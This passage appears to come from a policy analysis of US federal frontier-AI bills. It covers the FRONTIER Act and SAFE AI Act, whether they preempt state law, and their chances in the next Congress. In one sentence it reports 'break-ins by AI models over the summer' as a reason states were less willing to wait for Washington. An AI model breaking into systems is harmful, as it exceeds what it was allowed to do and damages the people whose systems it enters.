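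Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the clause in July. The narrower version would have stopped states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, with no three-year limit. States could still have protected children, decided what AI their own agencies buy, and regulated businesses that use AI. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office.

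By December none of the three bills preempted stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The break-ins by AI models over the summer had made it harder to argue that states should wait for Washington. Also, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so an immediate ban on state rules would leave little regulation in the meantime.

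Under a federal minimum, developers would lose the single national standard that many of them wanted. A company could satisfy CAISI and still break a stricter California rule on the pace of development. Congress could compromise by overriding only state rules that conflict with a federal decision about a particular model, and only once the federal standards are in force. States could then keep their disclosure laws and add to them, but a developer would not face a second regulator that could stop the same release.

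### Prospects in the next Congress

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including the newer proposals, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The July FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had three Republican and two Democratic sponsors but was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

Democrats won control of both houses in November, so they will run the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Trahan already sits on Energy and Commerce. But a law needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need Republican support. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the current versions.

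Preemption could be the hardest part to negotiate. Trump has asked Congress for a single national standard, and Obernolte spent months trying to get one. Democrats who have just dropped preemption would want something in return for restoring it, probably stronger federal powers. The resulting bill could give developers fewer regulators but a stricter federal review. OpenAI and Anthropic might accept that more readily than Meta or smaller companies would.

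Some Republicans see political reasons to act. Representative Nathaniel Moran has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. But the administration has focused on voluntary promises, and its task force did not discuss new laws at its first official meeting. Trump could more easily sign a bill that writes the accord into law than one that creates a licensing system.

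Even after a quick agreement, developers would wait a long time for new rules. If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act on July 1, 2027, most of it would take effect on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. The next administration would then apply standards that Trump's officials had written. It could amend them, but it would have to publish the changes first and defend them in court.
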